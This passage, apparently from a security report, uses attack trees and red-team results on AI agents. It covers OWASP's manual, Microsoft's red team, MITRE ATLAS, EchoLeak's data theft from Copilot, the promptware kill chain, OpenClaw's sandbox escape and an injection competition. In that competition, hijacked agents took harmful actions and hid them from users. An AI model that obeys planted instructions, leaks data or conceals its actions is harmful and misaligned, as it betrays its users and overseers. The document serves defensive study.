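The system did worst on combinations of flaws, which are the main reason to build an attack graph. Four exercises required two kinds of flaw, and the graphs included both kinds for only one of those exercises. Stevanovic and Wachter could not yet tell how many errors came from each of the scanners, the conversion into facts and the rules.

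Their results also show that reaching the attacker's goal is weak evidence that a graph is accurate. The system's graphs reached the goal in every exercise, including the 24 in which they missed every flaw that a solver needed. ATAG's case studies offer no stronger evidence, because its graphs reach goals that the researchers had already reached themselves.

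## How red-team exercises are organised: OWASP's manual and Microsoft's operations

A red-team exercise can replace some of the estimates in an attack tree with results from testing the system. OWASP has published a procedure for running one on an AI system, and Microsoft's AI red team has described what it learned from testing the company's products.

### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases. An earlier document, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), organised the subject by what to examine: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running. The manual follows the order of the work instead. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment:

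| Phase | What the team starts with | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The owner's reasons for testing | Objectives, a team with the right skills, and rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | The agreed target | A picture of the target's design, behaviour and defences |
| Attack surface mapping | That picture and lists of known threats | A map of entry points, trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails, and a test plan |
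| Exploitation | The test plan | Working attacks, grouped by the harm they aim at |
| Persistence | Working attacks | Evidence of whether a compromise outlasts one chat session or opens up restricted actions |
| Impact assessment | Confirmed compromises | A list of exposed data, an estimate of how far the damage could spread, and a severity rating |
| Reporting | All the results | Reproducible scores, and reports for executives, engineers and compliance staff |
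| Remediation | Confirmed attacks | Detection rules, and tests to repeat on later versions |

The team draws up attack paths during attack surface mapping. It marks every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then uses catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS to decide what to test at each point. *MATRA*'s analysts similarly place techniques on a data-flow diagram, so a business that already has an attack tree built this way has done much of this phase. In *5. AI security testing*, a separate OWASP guide, testers also identify threats and develop attack scenarios from them before running tests.

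The map will probably need changes later. If the team finds during the persistence phase that it can write to an agent's memory, every future session has a new entry point, and the paths that start there need testing too.

Separate phases for persistence and impact discourage a team from stopping at the first bad output. An agent might follow an injected instruction once, in a session with no access to anything valuable, or it might store the instruction and act on it a week later with someone's credentials. Each would count as one success in the exploitation phase, but the second is a much bigger problem.

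### What the manual measures

NeuralTrust names four measures in the draft: attack success rate, pass@k, recall and false-positive rate. Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models, where it is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. For a red team, the equivalent is the chance that at least one of k attacks works. The usual estimate, from n attempts with s successes, is:

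pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an attack works in 3 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 6%, but its pass@10 is about 50%. Pass@10 is more useful to the owner of a system that lets strangers try ten times.

Recall and false-positive rate describe detectors, such as a filter on incoming messages. Recall is the share of real attacks the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. They need to appear together, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and 10 of the 10,000 messages that arrive each day are attacks. It catches nine or ten attacks a day, but it also flags about 200 harmless messages, and whoever reviews them may soon stop looking closely.

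In the remediation phase, the team turns each successful attack into a regression test that runs automatically when developers change the system. The team also gives the defenders a way to detect the attack. A regression test for a language model needs many runs, because an attack that still works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row and appearing fixed. The test covers only the attack the team found, and a real attacker can try a variation.

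### Microsoft's operations

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and it published eight lessons from them the following January. It also published the form in which it describes a finding, which has five parts. Each one corresponds to something in an attack tree:

| Part of a finding | What it records | Counterpart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
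| System | The model or application under test | The system the tree covers |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | The threat model |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | What the team did | The attack path |
| Weakness | The flaw that made it possible | A precondition |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The root |

The actor can be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and *MATRA* likewise counts accidents as a threat source.

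Microsoft's team tests whole systems as well as models, mostly because real attackers do not limit themselves to the model. Much academic research studies attacks that require calculations on a model's internal parameters. The team found that simpler methods, such as writing prompts by hand or combining several small weaknesses in different parts of a product, often work at least as well. In one application that used generative AI to process video, the team found a flaw that testing the model alone would have missed. An outdated video-handling component let an attacker make the server send requests to internal resources by uploading a malicious file.

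The harm also depends on the product. A model that sometimes invents details is a small problem in a creative-writing assistant and a serious one in a tool that summarises patients' records. The team therefore first asks what a system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards from possible harms to attacks, as an analyst does when drawing an attack tree from the root.

Model tests are still worth running, since a weakness in one model can affect every product that uses it. But the results don't always carry over to an application, because its filters may stop an attack that works on the model alone, and its tools may turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action.

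### What to automate

Microsoft began with mostly manual testing, but couldn't keep up as the number of products grew and newer models could also process images and audio and use tools. The team built PyRIT, an open-source program that can send large numbers of test inputs, vary them and score the responses. Automation lets a small team cover many more kinds of harm. The team can also repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works, which testers seldom do by hand.

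The team gives several reasons for keeping people involved. Someone has to decide which harms matter in a given product. Automated scoring works reasonably well for content such as offensive language, but the team found it less reliable for specialised subjects such as medicine and needed experts to assess those answers. People who know a language and its culture can recognise harms that a translated English test would miss. The team also examined how chatbots respond to users in distress, which requires judging how a vulnerable person would take the answer.

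Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so some of this division of labour is probably out of date. A current model may well grade a medical answer better than a red-teamer without medical training. But the owner still has to decide what counts as unacceptable, and an automated scorer can miss the same problems as the system it tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of this problem. Developers who used language models to attack other models scored the results with classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, so the classifiers recognised only the kinds of offensiveness in those collections.

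A sensible check is to have people read a sample of the results, including attempts that the software scored as failures. If they read only the attempts scored as successes, they can find false alarms but not missed attacks.

### How a tree and an exercise improve each other

A large attack tree has more paths than a team can test, so the team should start with those where a result could change a decision. In *MATRA*'s customer-data scenario, the final risk score depends on how much skill it takes to send the data out, so an exercise in which inexperienced people attempt that step would help determine the score. In the hospital example, the owner would learn little from testing how easily someone can steal an API key while other preconditions remain much easier to meet.

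The results then go back into the tree. Measured success rates replace estimated ones, and a team that gets in by a route nobody had drawn adds a branch. The new branch is often the more valuable finding, because a wrong number affects one step, while a missing branch can make a whole set of defences look adequate. A failed attempt lowers a step's estimated likelihood but does not justify deleting the step, because someone with more time or a different approach might succeed.

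Teams should also test some paths from start to finish, because defences may fail on the same inputs. Suppose a team tests a filter and an agent separately and multiplies the results to estimate that 1% of attacks will get past both. If 60 of 1,000 injected instructions get through when the two are tested together, the actual rate is about six times the attack tree's estimate.

Attack trees need updating and red-team exercises need repeating as developers replace models and add tools. Microsoft's team concludes that no one can make an AI system completely secure, and that defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker, as with Schneier's safe.

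### From tree nodes to audit requirements

A company may also need to show an auditor why it has a particular defence. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Christian Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's guide, links each step in an attack tree to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. (Schneider is not the Schneier of the safe example.) AIUC-1 has about fifty requirements, and an accredited auditor issues a certificate for one year, with retests every quarter.

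Schneider's method starts with discovery, in which the analyst maps the system, lists the places where an attacker could introduce content, and traces realistic attacks through the system. The analyst then draws trees for the highest-risk scenarios and chooses defences. In the last phase, the analyst asks what would happen if each defence failed or if the attacker knew about it. Schneider writes the root of each tree as a sentence that names an attacker, a goal and a consequence, to keep it specific.

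The worked example concerns a coding assistant that gets tools from MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The attacker is the author of a malicious server who wants a developer's credentials. In outline, the tree is:

- Steal credentials and use them to deploy backdoored code (AND)
  - The developer installs a malicious server that looks harmless
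  - Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
    - The tool's description contains them
    - A legitimate tool changes after approval
  - The server can read stored credentials
  - The agent can connect to the attacker's address

Schneider labels each step with a risk from OWASP's list for AI agents. A table that OWASP published in May 2026 then gives the AIUC-1 requirements relevant to that risk. The analyst still has to pick a specific defence and check that it fits, because the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". The fit varies a lot:

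| Step | Relevant requirement | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious server | Due diligence on suppliers | It concerns suppliers of models, so applying it to a tool's author needs a written justification |
| Change a tool after approval | Detection of altered tool definitions | It is optional, and it misses a tool that keeps its definition but behaves differently |
| Read stored credentials | Prevention of unauthorised agent actions | It applies by default |
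| Connect to the attacker's address | Prevention of unauthorised agent actions | It applies by default |

The check for altered tool definitions shows why Schneider writes down the link. In May, OWASP listed it among eight defences that its guidelines called for but AIUC-1 lacked or covered only in part. The July revision of AIUC-1 added it, but only as an optional item. An engineer aligning the company's defences with the standard might remove the check as unnecessary, and the tree would be the only record of the attack it prevents. Schneider therefore treats the tree as the main record and derives the audit list from it. A company that derived its tree from the audit list could pass its audit while leaving an attack path open.

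The example also contains a mistake that a red-team exercise could reveal. The developer's installation of a malicious server is one of four steps under the AND node, so the tree treats it as necessary for every attack. But if a legitimate tool changes after approval, the developer never installed a malicious server. As drawn, the tree wrongly implies that vetting servers at installation blocks every path. A team could show this by testing a change to an approved tool in a controlled setting, and the analyst could then move the installation step under the branch that needs it. The error is only in the simplified diagram, since Schneider discusses servers that an attacker compromises after approval and recommends isolation and network limits for that case.

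Audits and exercises produce different evidence. An auditor may accept a configuration file as proof that an agent can contact only approved services, while a red team can try to send data out through one of those services, as someone did with Claude Cowork. AIUC-1 requires adversarial testing, so the results of an exercise can serve as audit evidence. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* similarly links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act.

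### Whether red teaming can count as assurance

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times as a way to make AI safe. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the term covered practices too varied for anyone to rely on it. They examined six public exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what to test, who should do it or what to report.

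The time spent on the six exercises varied widely. Some crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. When time was short, some testers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, which left harder attacks untested. Only half of the exercises came with public examples of the harmful behaviour found, and none came with a full account of what the exercise cost. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

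Sixty-nine of the 104 papers dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. Much of the work then called red teaming would have been little help to someone who wanted to know whether an attacker could compromise a system.

Feffer and colleagues saw some value in the exercises, as all six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to treating red teaming as an answer to every risk, which they said came close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions for each exercise. Before it starts, the team should state which version of the system it will test, against what threat model, and how it will judge success. During the exercise, it should record its members, methods,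 access and resources. Afterwards, it should report the results and costs, who will fix the problems, and how to tell whether the fixes worked.

OWASP's manual addresses much of this for a team that follows it. Planning sets the objectives and the mix of skills, attack surface mapping shows which tests the team chose, and reporting uses scores that others can reproduce. Remediation is the clearest improvement. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether developers had dealt with the problems found, whereas a regression test leaves a record of this.

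But teams that follow the same procedure may put in very different amounts of effort. Two teams could complete the same eight phases, one in three days and the other in six months, and the shorter exercise might produce the better-looking score because it found fewer problems. The manual is also voluntary, so it can't be used to force a company to publish its results or delay a release. Feffer and colleagues worried that internal teams would be reluctant to recommend stopping a release and that external teams would lack the power to enforce it, and a better testing procedure doesn't solve either problem.

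If a company says it followed OWASP's manual, the customer has some assurance about the process but very little about the system's resilience. To judge resilience, the customer would need to know at least which version of the system the team attacked, what access and how many attempts the team had, and which attack paths it left untested. The quality of the testers also matters, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project publishes separate criteria for choosing a red-teaming provider or tool.

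## Real and demonstrated attacks recorded as ordered steps

A red team knows which steps it took, but anyone else describing an attack has to reconstruct them, usually from a researcher's disclosure or a vendor's advisory. Several groups publish such reconstructions for attacks on AI systems, with the steps in order. Each one gives someone drawing an attack tree a path that has worked at least once.

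### Tactics, techniques and case studies

The best-known collection is ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. ATLAS calls an attacker's aim at a given moment a tactic, such as persistence (keeping a foothold after the first session ends), and the method a technique, such as planting a false note in an agent's memory. A case study lists the techniques of one attack in order, with the tactic that each served. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a copy of one such case study, has 18 steps and 17 techniques.

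An analyst can use a tactic as an intermediate goal in a tree and put techniques under it as alternative ways to reach it. *MATRA*'s analysts already take techniques from catalogues like this one. The case studies add the order of the steps but don't show which were necessary. An early step may have only made a later one easier, and an analyst who copies the record straight into a tree turns that step into a precondition. ATAG's rules had this flaw because they allowed the mailbox leak only after the agent had revealed its instructions.

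MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE (2026) listed 16 tactics and 101 techniques in its 27 May release. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, counts 57 case studies, 35 mitigations and 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques. Much of the growth is recent. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 20 new case studies from one phase of a project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The project also began turning recorded attacks into tests, starting with scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester swap in different models.

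MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced maturity levels, which show how good the evidence is for each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or another realistic test, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack.

OWASP's top-ten lists, one for applications built on language models and another for agents, rank kinds of weakness without showing the order in which an attacker would exploit them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches the steps of one attack to five of the ten entries in the 2023 language-model list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information and overreliance. A developer could check a product against all five without seeing how an outsider would get from prompt injection to disclosure of sensitive information. The entry numbers also change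 between editions, so LLM06 meant disclosure of sensitive information in the 2023 list but means excessive agency in the 2025 list.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Aim Labs, a security research group, found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

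The attacker in this threat model is an outsider who wants confidential information from a company. They can't log in to Copilot, but they can send an employee an email. The employee only has to use Copilot as usual. Most of the defences below are among those that Reddy and Gujral propose:

| Stage | What it relied on | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An email brings in hidden instructions | Microsoft's injection filter mistook them for ordinary business text | A filter that recognised them |
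| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question | Outside email and internal files entered the model's input together | Keeping outside content separate from internal data |
| Copilot's answer includes a web address that contains confidential data | The filter for outside links missed one way of writing them | Removing every outside address, however Copilot writes it |
| The employee's app requests that address | The app loaded images automatically | Not loading images in Copilot's answers |
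| The request reaches the attacker | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Not approving services that forward requests |

A defence at any of these five stages would have stopped the attack in the form that Aim Labs demonstrated, but the defences are not equally good. Reddy and Gujral also describe an earlier version that stops after the third stage and waits for the employee to click the link. As a tree, the two versions look like this in outline:

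- Confidential data reaches the attacker (SAND)
  - The email gets past the injection filter
  - Copilot retrieves it along with internal data
  - Copilot's answer contains the attacker's address
  - Something requests that address (OR)
    - The employee clicks a link
    - The app loads an image through an approved service

Blocking images or the approved service closes only the last branch, so the attacker would still get the data whenever an employee clicked the link. Removing the address from the answer closes both branches. The stolen data left through an approved address, as it did through Claude Cowork's connection to Anthropic.

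Separating outside content from internal data would act even earlier in the attack, and Reddy and Gujral think a strict separation could have blocked it. Their example is a weaker version that tags outside text and instructs the model not to follow commands inside the tags, which only makes the model less likely to follow them. Under a strict separation, Copilot would never combine outside email with internal files, so it also couldn't answer a question such as what a customer's latest message means for a project.

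### The promptware kill chain

A "kill chain" divides an attack into standard stages so that people can compare different attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for attacks that begin with a prompt injection. Bruce Schneier, whose article popularised attack trees, is one of the four researchers. They argue that these attacks now behave like malware and that developers who concentrate on blocking injections neglect the later stages.

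They sorted 36 published studies and incidents, from February 2023 to January 2026, into seven stages. Counting the entries in their list of cases gives these totals:

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | They get past a restriction, for instance with a jailbreak | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The compromised model looks for data and tools it can reach | 1 |
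| Persistence | The instructions outlast a single use of the model | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

Three cases reach two stages, 11 reach three, 13 reach four, nine reach five and none reaches six. In total, 22 cases reach at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives "at least" 21.

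Attackers can skip most stages. The main exception is command and control, which needs persistence first, because an attacker can't keep directing an application that loses the instructions after one answer. It also needs an application that fetches content from the internet. An analyst can add both preconditions directly to an attack tree. Reconnaissance comes after entry here, whereas in older kill chains the attacker studies the target beforehand. Reconnaissance is probably rare in the list because researchers usually design demonstrations for products they already understand.

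In Brodt and colleagues' figures, attacks covered an average of 2.7 stages of the chain in 2023, 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 in 2025–26. They conclude that attacks have steadily come to cover more of the chain, but the figures support a weaker claim, because 2023 has only three cases and the average barely rose after 2024. The maximum has not risen since March 2024, when Morris II, an experimental worm that copies itself between email assistants, covered five stages.

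The totals also depend on how the researchers classify borderline steps. EchoLeak's four stages include persistence because the malicious email stays in the mailbox, where Copilot can retrieve it again. CamoLeak, an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, used text in a code repository, which also stays in place, but the researchers did not count this as persistence and gave the attack three stages. They counted EchoLeak's mixing of outside email with internal data as privilege escalation, although it is not a jailbreak in the usual sense.

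An attack with only two stages can still steal data, so the number of stages doesn't measure harm. The stages are also too broad for choosing a defence. In EchoLeak, the link filter, the automatic image loading and the approved service all fall within "action on objective", so the kill chain doesn't show whether a fix closes one branch or both. Brodt and colleagues offer the kill chain as a tool for structured thinking, and it works well as a checklist. An analyst whose tree ends at the injection can go through the later stages and check whether the system allows each one.

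### Four OpenClaw cases in one graph

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw combines separate records. It covers four attacks that security researchers reported between 25 January and 3 February 2026.

In the first attack, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored credentials from a configuration file, and gained full control of the agent's container by chatting with the agent. The second attack hid a malicious prompt in a skill, an add-on that users download. Flaws in the skill registry helped the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. In the third, one click on a link let an attacker change the agent's settings and run commands on the user's machine. In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, which then took new commands from a remote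 server.

MITRE drew all four cases as one graph and looked for techniques that recur. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoint techniques". Defending a shared step can hinder several attacks at once, but a true chokepoint is a step that every path has to pass through, and four cases can't rule out a path around it. When MITRE published the investigation, it listed no mitigation for configuration changes and noted that it was still looking into the matter.

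The trees from the earlier case studies give each defence a fixed value, as if it stayed in place throughout the attack, but in the one-click case the attacker switched off the user's confirmation and escaped the sandbox on the way to the goal. *MATRA* lists a weakened security setting as a separate harm, but its tree for stolen customer data has no step in which the attacker removes a defence. An owner who relies on a sandbox or human approval should add such a step and check whether the agent can change the settings that control those defences.

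MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely attackers are to use it. That is better than nothing, but a technique that one criminal used once has the same maturity level as one that criminals use every day.

### Taking 98 sources apart

An ATLAS case study describes a whole attack. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) instead broke the literature into its smallest distinct parts in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on AI agents. They screened 186 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. They extracted 284 "atomic attacks" from these sources.

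Two attacks count as distinct if they differ in mechanism, the kind of weak point they target, the access the attacker needs, how the malicious content gets in, or what triggers it. Differences in wording, victim model or goal are not enough. Malicious instructions in a web page and in an email may therefore count as one attack. Two attacks that arrive in the same add-on are separate if one needs the model to obey some text and the other runs program code.

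Each attack belongs to one of eight classes, according to its main cause:

| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and the interfaces that connect them | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and the software supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Poisoned memory or retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | 14 |
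| Attacks between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulated goals and plans | 11 | 4 |

Two people coded the sources independently, and a resolver settled disagreements by rechecking the documents. In one case, a backdoor took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder labeled it a tool attack and the other a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor because the tool was only where the damage appeared.

The two coders chose the same class for 78.62% of the 159 attacks that both had found and classified. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.75, a good result for a judgement like this. They agreed much less about what counted as an attack. One found 280 and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 different attacks they found between them were on both lists. The classes are therefore fairly reliable, but another team could easily arrive at a total well above or below 284.

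The review's most useful details for drawing a tree are about when attacks take effect. In 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, nothing happens until the agent recalls the poisoned item. In 33 attacks, malicious content in a tool's description takes effect only when the agent selects or calls the tool. A tree should show planting and activation as separate steps under a SAND node, because a defender may have days between them to find the planted content. A red team that tests one session at a time would miss many of these attacks.

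Truong-Le and colleagues also recorded 660 cases in which a source linked a specific defence to a specific attack. Someone had tested the defence against that attack in only 278 of them. The protection was strong in 32 of those tests, partial in 107 and limited in 139. An analyst who adds a defence to a tree because a paper recommends it should therefore start with low expectations. Of the 452 defences, only 14 repair or remove what a successful attack has compromised, and only two help an organisation recover.

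### Published attacks and actual attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts describe the literature, not how often attacks happen. A few papers that each list many variants can make a class the largest. Tool attacks are the largest class and outnumber prompt injections, even though they come from 21 sources and prompt injections come from 38.

The dates of published cases have a similar problem. Eight of the 36 cases in the promptware list are from August 2025, when Las Vegas hosted two large hacking conferences and the researcher Johann Rehberger was publishing flaws in AI tools almost daily. The cluster reflects when researchers chose to publish and isn't evidence that criminals were unusually busy.

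Most of the well-documented cases are also demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because Copilot was a product in daily use, but there was no evidence that anyone had used the exploit against a customer. All four OpenClaw cases came from researchers. Brodt and colleagues cite the $47,000 loss from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first real financial harm, but Freysa was a public game whose players paid for each attempt to persuade the agent to hand over its money. Real intrusions are probably underrepresented, since a victim may never notice a stolen file and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

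A published case can rule out a rating of "impossible" when someone scores a tree. EchoLeak, for example, showed that stolen data can leave through an assistant's answer even if the assistant can't send email. One case isn't enough to estimate a probability, though, because researchers publish the attempt that worked and rarely mention how many failed first.

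## A public red-team competition against 13 models

Organisers of a red-team competition can count failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas published case studies rarely include the failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition in which members of the public tried to hijack AI agents by planting text in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read. They succeeded against each of the 13 models at least once.

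Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran the competition and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave feedback on the scoring. Some of the companies whose models were attacked therefore influenced the test, and Anthropic's models did best. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so the attackers probably didn't favour any company's models, but the companies may still have influenced the choice of scenarios.

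### The scenarios

Each of the 41 scenarios has a harmless request from a user, one place where the attacker controls the text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it works on code, and in eight it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the attacker has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. These harmful actions resemble what the agent already does, so a defender couldn't catch them just by looking for an unusual tool.

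The coding scenarios use copies of open-source projects and transcripts of real coding sessions. The other scenarios are more artificial. A language model generated some of the tool results, and Gray Swan built simple web pages for the computer-use agents.

### Concealment and the two judges

People who use an agent usually read its final reply and skip the long log of what it did, so an attacker who controls the reply can hide the attack from them. Earlier tests of agents had mostly ignored this, so Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in the reply.

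A program judged the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the ones the attacker wanted. A language model judged the reply on one to three criteria, scoring each from 0 to 10 with a pass mark of 7. Concealment was always one of the criteria, and some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. Gray Swan based the pass mark on its experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different mark would have changed the success rates and might have changed the ranking of models with similar rates.

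Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model. In the seven that used only the program, an attack could succeed even if the reply revealed the attack.

The requirement to conceal the attack lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the requirement in only 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is the relevant one for a harm such as a stolen password, which the attacker has whether or not the user notices. A user who notices can still limit the damage by changing the password.

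A model that takes harmful actions less often can still be more likely to conceal them. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than Nova 1 Premier, but when it did take the harmful action, it concealed this in its reply more often, 38% of the time compared with 33%. An analyst drawing an attack tree should therefore treat the action and its concealment as separate steps, and leave out concealment if the attacker doesn't need it.

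### Success rates

The competition lasted three weeks, had a prize pool of $40,000 and attracted 464 participants. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Their main results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios and exclude the first four, which were an initial round.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The researchers divided successes by all attempts, submitted or not, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions alone would give 12.8% but leave out most of the failures.

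| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, after an average of about 320 attempts per scenario. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

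Attacks succeeded most often against tool-use agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, were most vulnerable in computer use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the less realistic scenarios may make agents look more vulnerable than they are in practice.

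Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks, but the average attempt did not become much more effective. Some successes may not have been new kinds of attack, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so an attacker could change a few words of a working attack and have it counted again. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 came in sudden runs when participants found templates that they could reuse.

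### Uneven effort and the link with capability

Participants chose which models to attack without knowing their names. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000. GPT-5.1 was available only for the last part of the competition. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Dziemian and colleagues still think the differences in success rate mostly reflect the models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate, so a model probably didn't look robust just because few people tried it. But these counts don't account for who attacked each model. If the best attackers spent most of their time on models they were already beating, the weak models would look even weaker.

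The researchers compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation (−0.31) was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

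Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it. When the researchers later tested Kimi K2 both ways, repeated attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. A lack of reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain Gemini's poor result, and Opus 4.5 might have done even better with reasoning turned on.

### Attacks that transfer

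After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them all on every model that could run them. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because each attack had already worked at least once. They ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally broken:

| Model originally broken | How often the attacks worked on other models |
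|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. It may also be that an attack good enough to beat a strong defence will usually beat a weaker one. Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, so each percentage in the first row could be off by about 15 points. An error of that size is far too small to explain the difference between the first and last rows.

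CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way pattern, which means that a developer learns little from testing with attacks on weak models. Gray Swan published the competition software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, but withheld the stronger attacks to prevent misuse. A leading model should therefore score well on the public set. Gray Swan offers to run the full set on request.

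Transfer also changes the probabilities in an attack tree. Suppose an attacker has to fool both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same text. Opus's competition rate was 0.5%, and attacks that had broken it worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, which gives at least 0.22% for fooling both. That is about five times the 0.04% you get by multiplying Opus's rate by Gemini's 8.5%, as if the two were independent.

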